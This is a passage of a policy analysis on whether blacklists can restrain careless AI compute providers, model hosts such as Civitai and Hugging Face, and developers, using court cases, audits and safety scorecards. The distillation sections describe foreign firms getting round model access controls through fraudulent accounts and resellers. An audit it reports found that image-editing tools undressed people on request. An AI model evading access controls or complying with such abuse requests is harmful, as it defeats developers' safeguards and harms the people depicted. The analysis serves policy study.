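There is good evidence that SemiAnalysis has got providers to repair faults, but less evidence that its grades caused the repairs. Some providers were still exposing customers' data when Nanos and colleagues tested them in 2026, although the second edition of the rating had appeared in 2025. The grades had evidently not been enough to make those providers find the faults themselves.

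A detailed private notice with a deadline did lead to repairs, much as in Vasek and Moore's trial with infected websites. Grades may have helped by making providers take SemiAnalysis seriously, since providers tend to answer emails from a firm that publishes a widely read ranking. Sending identical notices to rated and unrated providers and comparing how quickly they respond could test this.

Ratings are less promising as a way to get providers to check their customers. A company renting chips will pay more for a cloud that keeps strangers from reading its data. But it has little reason to care whether the cloud also rents to a Chinese shell company or a gang of hackers, and it may dislike filling in identity forms. A rating that rewarded strict checks could even drive customers away. To encourage such checks, a lister would need the support of chip sellers, landlords or lenders, who don't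 have to use the service themselves.

### What a listing could do to total harm

Nobody has measured any of the terms in the total-harm formula, 1 − k − m × v, for a compute provider. In the formula, k is the share of harmful activity that stays, m is the share that moves, and v is the relative harm after moving. The Megaspeed case and the structure of the industry give some idea of their size.

In the first year or two, k is likely to be high, because the Entity List stops new chips from arriving but leaves the old ones running. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips and had planned to buy 50,000 more, and all 150,000 would serve dangerous customers. After a listing, two-thirds of that activity stays where it is. If customers replace two-thirds of the cancelled capacity with chips at other providers, m is about 0.22. With v at 1, harm falls by 11%. If the moved activity becomes one and a half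 times as harmful, the benefit disappears.

The effect of a listing should grow over time. Chips break, and because Megaspeed's listing covers every item subject to American export rules, even spare parts now need a licence. Newer chips also do the same work more cheaply, so customers with a choice will gradually leave a cloud provider that can't upgrade. A lister that wants faster results might do better to approach the provider's landlord, because even 100,000 chips are useless without a building and a power supply. The provider could move the chips to another site, but moving that many takes months and is hard to hide.

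A listing moves less activity elsewhere when there are few alternative suppliers. Customers of a listed cloud provider can easily switch to one of hundreds of others, but the provider itself will have trouble finding another chip supplier, because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them.

Customers may already have another provider. AsiaOne reports that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in Southeast Asia. To switch, a customer that rents remotely only has to copy its data and programs to the new provider's machines, which may take a few days. This is the main reason to think m could be large unless the lister acts against careless providers as a class or also names the customer.

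The size of an order limits this movement to some extent. A developer that wants 50,000 connected chips in one place has few providers to choose from, and most of those will have promised their capacity to other customers. The developer may have to wait a year or accept slower chips. But a group that wants eight chips for a weekend can rent them almost anywhere.

The American data-centre rule also misses small customers. Its threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform roughly 8 × 10²³ operations in a month, about two and a half times what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. A frontier model takes far more than that today, but a customer could do much more by renting for a year, or by renting just under the threshold at several data centres if BIS doesn't count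 the rentals together.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Criminals who want to write malicious software or produce abusive images can download an open model and run it on a single server, or sometimes on a gaming computer, so even a perfectly enforced list of compute providers would barely slow them down.

It is harder to guess whether moved activity becomes more harmful. A customer that leaves Megaspeed for a large American cloud will face better record-keeping and stricter checks, so v would be below 1. If the customer moves to a data centre in China with Chinese chips, American investigators lose what little view they had of it, though the customer may also get less computing power for its money. The answer could differ for each customer, and a government would have to follow the biggest ones after the listing to find out. That should be feasible with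 Megaspeed, because its records include their names.

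## Model hosts: what happened when models were barred from one site

People can run an open model on a gaming computer without a cloud provider, but they still need somewhere to download it. Blacklisting a careless model host is meant to remove that source. The closest test is Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, which banned a whole class of models in May 2025. Nobody had formally blacklisted Civitai, but journalists publicised the abuse, and companies it relied on then left or applied pressure. A blacklist without legal force would have to work the same way.

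### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Visitors could download models to run on their own computers or generate images on the site. Most models that imitated real people were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general image generator to one face or style.

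In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described how Civitai's users could offer rewards for new models, including models of specific people. At least one request concerned a private person with no significant presence online. In December, 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, which generated images for Civitai's users, had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML first blocked all sexual images and then, within days of the report, dropped Civitai as a customer, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

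Civitai was still selling credits for generating images in May 2025, after losing OctoML, so it must have found computing power elsewhere. OctoML also had no control over models that people downloaded and ran at home. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images on the page were decent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found many models that exploited this gap, some with tags such as "nsfw" or "porn".

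Payment companies had more influence. Under pressure from them, Civitai changed its rules several times in spring 2025, including tightening its content rules on 23 April, but it still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy credits or start new memberships. Civitai also banned all models designed to recreate a real person's likeness in May.

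404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed that ban partly to new American and European regulation, so pressure from payment companies wasn't the only cause. But Civitai had kept these models through more than 18 months of bad publicity, then dropped them within weeks once its income was at risk. Its card processor was much harder to replace than a pirate site's advertising companies. A government can't freely copy this method, because the law limits how hard officials may press payment companies.

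### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models. Users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they worked faster after the announcement. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Although a warning with a deadline gives a cloud company time to reform, Civitai's warning let users copy the files before they were deleted. A host that bans a class of models would do better to disable downloads first and hear appeals afterwards.

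The 5,000 copies were a fraction of what Civitai had held. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the targets were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% imitated women.

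On these figures, the archivists moved roughly one model in seven to Hugging Face, though other copies may exist elsewhere. The models they moved may account for much more than a seventh of use, because downloads were very uneven. The 100 most popular models made up only 0.3% of the models but almost 10% of the downloads, and fans are most likely to keep copies of popular models.

Hugging Face had not been a major source of such models before. Hawkins and colleagues checked models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. The re-uploads broke Hugging Face's rules, which forbid sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown.

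Hugging Face responded slowly. The models were still up more than a week after the first press report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. After Transformer sent the company a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the linked models but left others, and did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the collection.

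A year later, Hugging Face still hosted many tools for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) found more than a dozen from one user, aimed at people in and around politics. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, although the site had removed some or all of their files.

This is surprising, because a general host loses almost no income when it deletes an abusive model. Hugging Face's revenue was running at $100 million a year in June 2026. Thorough moderation costing, say, $5 million a year would pay for itself if more than 5% of that revenue depended on it. Most likely, no important customer or supplier had threatened even that much. Civitai changed its rules because a company it needed was about to leave, while the pressure on Hugging Face came mostly from journalists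 with lists of links.

### What is known about the users

The files clearly survived, but nobody has published a comparison of how often people downloaded the same models before and after the ban. The closest baseline comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who recorded about 78,000 downloads a month for the deepfake models in their Hugging Face sample at the end of 2024. A new count that included the re-uploads would show whether much of Civitai's audience had moved to Hugging Face. It would still leave out people who already had a copy, which they can use to make any number of images.

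*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 harmful image models on eight sites up to May 2026. About 12% were still available after a ban on their original site. The biggest monthly increase in harmful models came in April 2025, mostly at an archive that indexes models from other hosts and publishes no content policy. Of the harmful models added to the archive that month, 79% arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

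This looks more like bulk copying than what Wang and colleagues call a migration, since large numbers of developers are unlikely to have moved their work on the same day. The developers also kept using Civitai, posting 451 new harmful models there in April and 446 in May.

The study counts as "harmful" anything that at least one of seven hosts prohibits or restricts, including ordinary nudity and copyrighted cartoon characters. Only 935 of the models imitated real people, but the search relied on what each model's page advertised, so this count doesn't show that the number had fallen sharply since 2024. The archive's files are mostly on Hugging Face, and about 80% of the repositories that hold them have a blank description or none. The archive's high download figures are also a poor guide to displacement, because it copies pages from other sites and may have copied their old download counts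 too.

Two studies of 4chan, an anonymous message board, give some idea of what the most motivated users did. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of them openly sexual. Almost all of the sexual models (98.7%) came through one archive, and the original host had deleted 63% at least once. These figures show that deletion at the source barely inconvenienced people who knew about the archive. They don't show what share of deleted models survive, because a model that had vanished everywhere would have no working link.

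The other study, *It Takes a Forum* (2026), found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have caused it. The rise could have ended because users had found a reliable new source and stopped asking, or because some lost interest.

Better evidence of displacement comes from MrDeepfakes, a notorious deepfake pornography site that shut down in 2025, a week after it became clear that Congress would pass a law against publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums with separate sections for different kinds of pornography. They used a weighted mix of the other sections to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the law and the closure. People shared and requested more deepfakes than estimated,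 and some forums gained new contributors.

So some of the activity moved to other forums despite a new criminal law. But the comparison covers only the forums that were still open. Total traffic would still have fallen if MrDeepfakes had carried more than those forums gained. The site also mainly offered finished videos, and people look for videos and models in different ways.

### Determined and casual users

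A model's weights are a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, whereas a listed cloud provider can't duplicate its chips. A ban on one site therefore removes only one copy, and a determined user can look for another elsewhere. Such a user can also make a new model. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials that needed as few as 20 photographs, a powerful home computer and about 15 minutes. Even if every host deleted every model of a given woman, a stalker with her photographs could make a new one the same day.

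Casual users depend much more on the host. Civitai offered them search tags, sample images, popularity rankings and a button that generated a picture without any installation. A folder of thousands of unlabelled files on Hugging Face offers none of these features. The archive's index restores some of them, but a visitor still has to know that the archive exists and how to run the model.

These two groups need separate calculations. In the total-harm formula, 1 − k − m × v, the share that stays (k) has to include people who go on using copies they downloaded before the ban, as well as any banned models that the host missed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some violating models remained accessible even after removals. The figures below are invented:

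| Users | Stays (k) | Moves (m) | Relative harm after moving (v) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, with no easy substitute | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | Harm falls 60% |
| Casual, with a one-click substitute | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | Harm falls 10% |
| Determined | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | Harm falls 5% |
| Determined, more harmful after moving | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 | Harm rises 4% |

The last row could describe users who end up on a forum where others teach them better techniques. If each group causes half the harm and no easy substitute exists, the ban reduces total harm by 32.5%. If a one-click substitute exists and determined users match the third row, the reduction is only 7.5%. The availability of easy tools could therefore matter more than the number of surviving files.

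Such tools exist on Hugging Face itself. Its "Spaces" are small programs that run in a web browser. In an image-editing Space, a visitor can upload a photograph, type an instruction and get an edited picture. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit that tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces on an artificial picture of a clothed person. Seven undressed the person in response to a plain request. In a wider review, only 3% of Spaces showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked users' requests.

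The auditors also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture. They recorded 1,081 different requests in a week, 73% of them sexual. Of those, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved celebrities, which suggests that the users differed from those of Civitai, whose collection featured film stars and singers.

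To protect privacy, the auditors kept no account or device data, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. The same person might have reworded a request and sent it again after getting an error. It is also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. Even so, tools that nobody had advertised as sexual received hundreds of these requests in a week, which makes the second row of the table more realistic than the first.

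Spaces are easier to control than downloadable weights because a Space stops working for everyone when the host shuts it down. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. The company also reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning pictures across the whole site wasn't technically possible. A week after the audit, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce such images. Testing each Space is a much smaller job than scanning every picture, so the prototype doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face's claim.

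France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). An EU ban due to take effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

### Whether to list the host, the model or the uploader

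Blacklisting all of Hugging Face would be drastic. It holds more than 2.9 million models and nearly a million datasets, and Forlini (2026) puts its users at 18 million individuals and 200,000 businesses. The 5,000 re-uploads make up less than 0.2% of its models. A university that complied with the listing would lose access to much of the world's open AI research, so most counterparties would probably ignore it, which would make later listings less of a threat. A specialised host with mostly abusive models is a better candidate, although naming it publicly could send it visitors.

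Listing individual models does the least damage to lawful research, but the list would need constant updating because the files are easy to rename. Publishing the names would also show users which models to look for. Hosts could instead privately share digital fingerprints of banned files, as Dutch image sites did with known abuse images. This would catch exact copies, such as the 9,982 identical files that Wang and colleagues found in two Hugging Face repositories, but would miss a model that someone had retrained from the same photographs.

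Hosts also tend to be inconsistent when they remove single models. Hugging Face once deleted models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in October 2026 the site took down a language model whose name advertised cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions. Many of the remaining models have only had their safety training removed, and security researchers may want such models for lawful work. The description-based rule suggested earlier would apply only to models openly offered for crime.

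Suspending uploaders looks like the most efficient approach. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts. On Civitai, one user uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders shared just one. Suspending the busiest accounts would remove many models at once and discourage people from building large collections. The owners could open new accounts, but they would have to upload everything again, and the host could block files it had already seen.

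Suspension can also remove harmless files. Only 365 of the 9,982 files in those twin repositories matched a model that Wang and colleagues had classed as harmful, though their search would have missed some harmful models. Uploaders should therefore get a chance to recover lawful work. There is little reason to publish the account names, since only the host can act on them.

A public list could then name a large host for one failure, such as leaving repeat uploaders' accounts open after documented notices or running image editors that fail a basic safeguard test. Customers could keep using the host for research while pressing it to fix that failure. Under the 72-hour test proposed earlier for abusive models, Hugging Face would have risked being listed in July 2025 because it left up some of the models Transformer had reported.

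The lister would still need a counterparty with influence over the host. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, which would give Hugging Face an owner with far more lawful business to protect than Civitai had. But Nvidia is also the chip seller whose help a lister would most need against careless compute providers, and it may be less willing to honour a list that includes its own subsidiary.

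## Developers: government lists, planned lists and safety scorecards

Model hosts distribute models made by others, so a blacklist of careless developers would act closer to the source of the risk. No government is known to keep such a list. American law already bars the developer DeepSeek from parts of the federal government, and Congress is considering bills that would name others. But these measures are based on a developer's country or its copying of American models, not on its safety. Safety judgements come from private scorecards, which carry no penalty.

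### Lists based on where a developer comes from

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that became famous in early 2025 for its strong, freely downloadable models. The US defence act for 2026, enacted in December 2025, effectively bans its app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the act also bans all of DeepSeek's models, and models from companies linked to DeepSeek's funder, from the Defense Department.

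Congress named DeepSeek in the law, so lawmakers didn't have to set a criterion or present evidence. DeepSeek probably can't get off this list unless Congress changes the law. Under the act, the defense secretary must also consider restricting other developers, including any based in an adversary nation or supporting China's military.

The *No Adversarial AI Act* would set a general rule for listing AI instead of naming individual developers. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risks in government purchases, would list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every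 180 days. Agencies would then have to consider removing the listed systems, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

To get a product off the list, its owner would have to certify that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the council would have to agree. Under the bill, an adversary entity includes any company at least 20% owned by people or firms from adversary countries. An American startup with a 25% Chinese investor could therefore seek removal by buying that investor out, but a developer in Hangzhou could not get off the list by changing its conduct.

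A list based on origin is easy to administer, because a company's headquarters are a matter of record. It may also keep official computers free of software that a hostile government could manipulate. But it gives a developer no reason to test its models more carefully.

### Lists based on copying American models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch.

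Developers often distill their own models, which is legitimate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets foreign companies that distill closed American models without permission. A company would qualify for a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" if it bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broke terms of service that forbid distillation. Officials could infer the company's purpose from the pattern of its queries, for example if hundreds of coordinated accounts all asked about programming shortly before the company launched a rival model that programs well.

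The list would cover attacks from the past year, and a name could stay on a government website for up to five years. The provision creating the list has no removal procedure. Listing would carry no automatic penalty, but the committee that controls the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add the attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. Firms that sell Chinese developers access to American models through fraudulent accounts would face the same two penalties.

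As introduced, the bill gives developers a warning period of sorts, because the Entity List vote concerns only attacks that take place after the government completes its first assessment. A developer that stopped by then would avoid it. But the assessment is due 180 days after enactment and the vote is due at 210 days, so the first vote would cover only about a month of conduct.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April 2026 and gave the State Department's role to the Commerce Department, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS. The memo argues that the three planned annual reports to Congress would be too few and end too soon, given how quickly new models appear. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that Congress might add the bill to the next annual defence act. By October, the full House and a Senate committee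 had passed versions of that act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. But in mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still calling on Congress to pass the Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act, in August 2026. It would direct the government to identify and publicly expose foreign companies behind distillation attacks, and would authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. The announcement from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), describes these penalties but no way for a company to earn removal. A third bill, from October, would have a federal agency write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan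 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Maldonado points out in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the Model Theft Act's criterion relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. If an American developer tightened its terms, a foreign customer could become eligible for a federal blacklist without doing anything new. The bill's definition covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack, whether it is in China, France or Canada. Maldonado would list only companies that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic copying.

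Maldonado also expects much of the evidence to come from American AI companies, which compete with the firms they accuse. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each company it lists. The government could also show the accused company the relevant records before publication, as Delft's researchers did with Dutch hosts. That would catch some errors, but it would tell a guilty company how its accusers had detected it.

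### The September 2026 advisory

The US government has already named companies without waiting for a law. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. Much of the traffic allegedly went through "transfer stations", resellers that hide their customers' locations.

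The advisory imposes no penalty. It recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected copiers. Worsening the answers could work better than a bad reputation, because it reduces what a developer gains from copying.

The advisory gives dates and lists models but publishes little of the underlying evidence, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. It dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, about eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, and one wrong date would not clear DeepSeek. But a company could point out this kind of error if it had a chance to reply before publication.

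The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to disguised access and broken terms of use, so a company could not clear itself just by showing that other developers also distill models.

Moonshot's record suggests that naming a company is not enough to stop it. In April 2026 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June, and in July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling that model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The September advisory repeats the charge. If it is true, Moonshot kept copying after the American government had named it to other countries. No public evidence yet shows whether any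 of the six companies has changed its conduct since September.

### A listing that officials approved and then held back

DeepSeek came close to a much heavier penalty in 2025, when a US interagency committee approved adding it to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. By June 2026 the Trump administration had still not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters investigation relayed in Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The case against DeepSeek was its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. Ferra.ru's *США отложили внесение китайского ИИ DeepSeek в чёрный список* (2026) reports that the list had not been updated since October 2025, the longest gap in ten years.

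DeepSeek apparently remains unlisted. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to list Chinese developers involved in distillation. The Megaspeed listing later that month included an Alibaba subsidiary but not DeepSeek. The government was therefore again willing to list companies with Chinese ties, at least outside China and under pressure from Congress.

The delay weakens the threat of listing for every other developer. Suppose copying saves a developer $200m a year and a listing would cost it $500m. It would stop if it thought its chance of being listed was above 40%. A developer that has watched officials approve more than 100 listings and publish none of them might put the chance at 10%, which reduces its expected loss to $50m.

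A low probability of being listed would matter less if it depended on the developer's conduct, but DeepSeek's treatment seems to have depended on relations between Washington and Beijing. A developer gains nothing by reforming if it expects to avoid listing while trade talks go well and to be listed when they fail.

Just Security defends this kind of discretion. If the president can choose whether to impose sanctions, officials can offer to spare a developer that stops copying and makes verifiable commitments. That is a good argument when officials use their discretion to bargain over the developer's conduct, but the reports about DeepSeek describe no such bargain.

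The Model Theft Act would fix only part of this problem. It would require the committee to vote on whether to list attackers, but the committee had already voted on DeepSeek when the delay began. The bill's public list of attackers would be harder to hold back because the government would be required to publish it. Avoiding a trade war may well be worth more than listing a few developers. But if a government wants banks and chip sellers to treat its list as a judgement about conduct, it should give the list to an agency that doesn't also handle trade talks.

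### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The overall grade is the average of the six. FLI publishes the results to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

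The first edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, graded six companies. The table shows grades from the next three editions and, where FLI gives them, scores on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The July 2025 grades come from FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
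| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026 scored higher the second time, but most of the gains were small. Between the two gradings, the number of indicators rose from 33 to 37 and the panel changed. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, and the changes to the indicators and panel may explain this as much as anything the company did.

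The grades partly measure openness, so a careful but secretive developer could easily get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot. FLI relies mostly on what companies publish, can't verify their claims, and acknowledges that it's hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For instance, it can't grade how much a company spends on protecting its weights, because companies rarely disclose this. One indicator records whether the company answered FLI's questionnaire. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a political position. In 2025 FLI also noted that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

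A company can also weaken an important safety commitment without its average score falling much. According to the 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall score was almost the same as a year earlier, and still the highest. If a blacklist had separate conditions, a company could not make up for breaking one by doing well on the others.

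### Whether the grades changed anything

FLI gives each company specific advice, so readers can check who followed it. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, the rules that protect employees who report dangers. By June 2026 only Anthropic had done so. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details or related procedures, while xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire.

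Anthropic, which already had the best grade, was the only one of the four to follow the advice in full. It had other reasons to publish, including California's SB 53, a law with whistleblower protections that took effect in January 2026. OpenAI had published its policy before the 2025 edition, but only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive non-disparagement clauses. That scandal may have done more to prompt publication than a general grade would have.

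The pattern is similar for safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will handle dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks before the 2026 edition. FLI itself links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. In 2025 it had also urged Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul, and DeepSeek to write one, but neither had done so a year later. Mistral, which is based in France, had no framework either, so the European deadlines did not lead every developer to publish one.

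It isn't clear that the grades caused any of these changes. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth may reflect a real improvement, but it doesn't show that Meta was trying to raise its rank. A better test would compare practices that FLI grades with similar ones that it doesn't. If the same companies improved faster on the graded practices, and no law or scandal explained the difference, the index would deserve some of the credit.

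At least one large buyer, the Defense Department, doesn't seem to have treated safety as the deciding factor. In December 2025, DeepSeek and xAI both had a D for safety. That month, Congress barred the department from using DeepSeek's models, and the department launched a platform to give its staff AI tools from companies including xAI. The department may have had good security reasons to distinguish between the two companies, but xAI had little reason to fear losing government business over a bad safety grade.

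### Which developers a safety blacklist could influence

A safety blacklist would have the most influence on large developers that sell to other businesses. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10bn a year and gets 30% of it from banks, hospitals and other customers that would honour the list. Better testing would cost it $200m, and delayed releases would cost it another $800m in sales. It would reform, because $1bn is well below the $3bn at risk. Such developers may also depend on investors who are nervous about lawsuits and on staff who want to work for a responsible company.

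The cost of delay is the weak point in this calculation. If the developer expected a rival to take over its market during the delay, it might put the loss at $5bn instead of $800m and decide to stay careless. Developers seem to reason this way. FLI's reviewers found safety frameworks that loosen their requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones, and the companies that say they would support a pause want their rivals to stop at the same time.

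A criterion that applied to every large developer on the same day would reduce this problem, because no rival could gain by releasing first. Similarly, the two tax havens are cheaper to close at the same time than one after the other. But an American or European lister could apply the criterion equally only to developers that depend on American or European customers, investors or suppliers, so other developers could keep releasing models.

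The lister would also have to consider how capable each developer's models are. A blacklist of every developer with an F would name xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose companies for the 2026 edition. Anthropic, which had the best grade, had built Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them. A moderately careful developer of the most powerful models may pose more risk than a careless developer of weaker ones, so it would make more sense to base the required precautions on what a model can do.

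Listing every developer without a published safety framework wouldn't help much either. This criterion is easy to check, and the list would currently include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, but any of them could get off it by writing a document. xAI has a framework and still received an F, partly because the framework doesn't tie a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release. Even OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its safety advisory group. The requirement suggested earlier, to publish test results that an outside tester confirms, would be harder to satisfy just by writing a document.

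Developers that can rely on their home market or their government have much less to lose from being listed. DeepSeek, for example, probably earned little from the Pentagon before the ban. Suppose a Chinese developer earns $300m a year, 5% of it from customers who would honour a Western list. It has $15m at risk, so it would not spend $50m on reform. It might gain customers at home if they saw the listing as a foreign attack on a national champion.

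A listing also can't recall weights already downloaded. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 with open weights set off an intense policy debate in the United States. Just Security cites a Taiwanese research institute's analysis that found other Chinese developers adopting the same capabilities through published methods and open weights, which are hard to restrict through controls on named companies. It also warns that full sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models. A listing could therefore burden lawful users while the models continued to spread.

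An Entity List entry could still affect a developer's next model, which needs chips. IAPS notes reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules were supposed to keep out of Chinese hands. If those reports are right, an entry would add little unless officials also found the sellers who supplied the chips. The best time to pressure such a developer is before it releases a model, while it still needs suppliers and can add safeguards. After the release, a list's publisher can do little more than warn users and ask hosts to take the weights down.

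## What court cases show about wrongful and selective listing

A blacklist can wrongly name a responsible provider or miss an irresponsible one. Wrongful listing is surprisingly common when most providers are responsible. Suppose that 10 of 200 compute providers are irresponsible, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags nine providers and wrongly flags about ten (5% of 190), so about half the names on the list are wrong even though the test sounds accurate.

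If 40 of the 200 were careless, the same test would correctly flag 36 providers and wrongly flag only eight. A lister would therefore do better to test providers that have already drawn complaints than to screen the whole industry. It could also retest every flagged provider. If the two tests err independently, about eight of the nine careless providers will fail again, but only one in twenty of the careful ones will, so the list will probably contain one wrong name or none. However, the lister will now miss two careless providers instead of one, and customers who leave the eight listed providers may move to those two.

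A second test helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistake, for example because both rely on the same misread document. The accused company is the most likely to notice such a mistake, much as the Dutch host IP Volume found errors in the university's data.

Almost all court cases are about wrongful listings, because the public can rarely sue when a lister leaves out a careless company. The cases also can't show how often companies are wrongly listed, since most listed companies never go to court.

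### Kadi and the right to an answer

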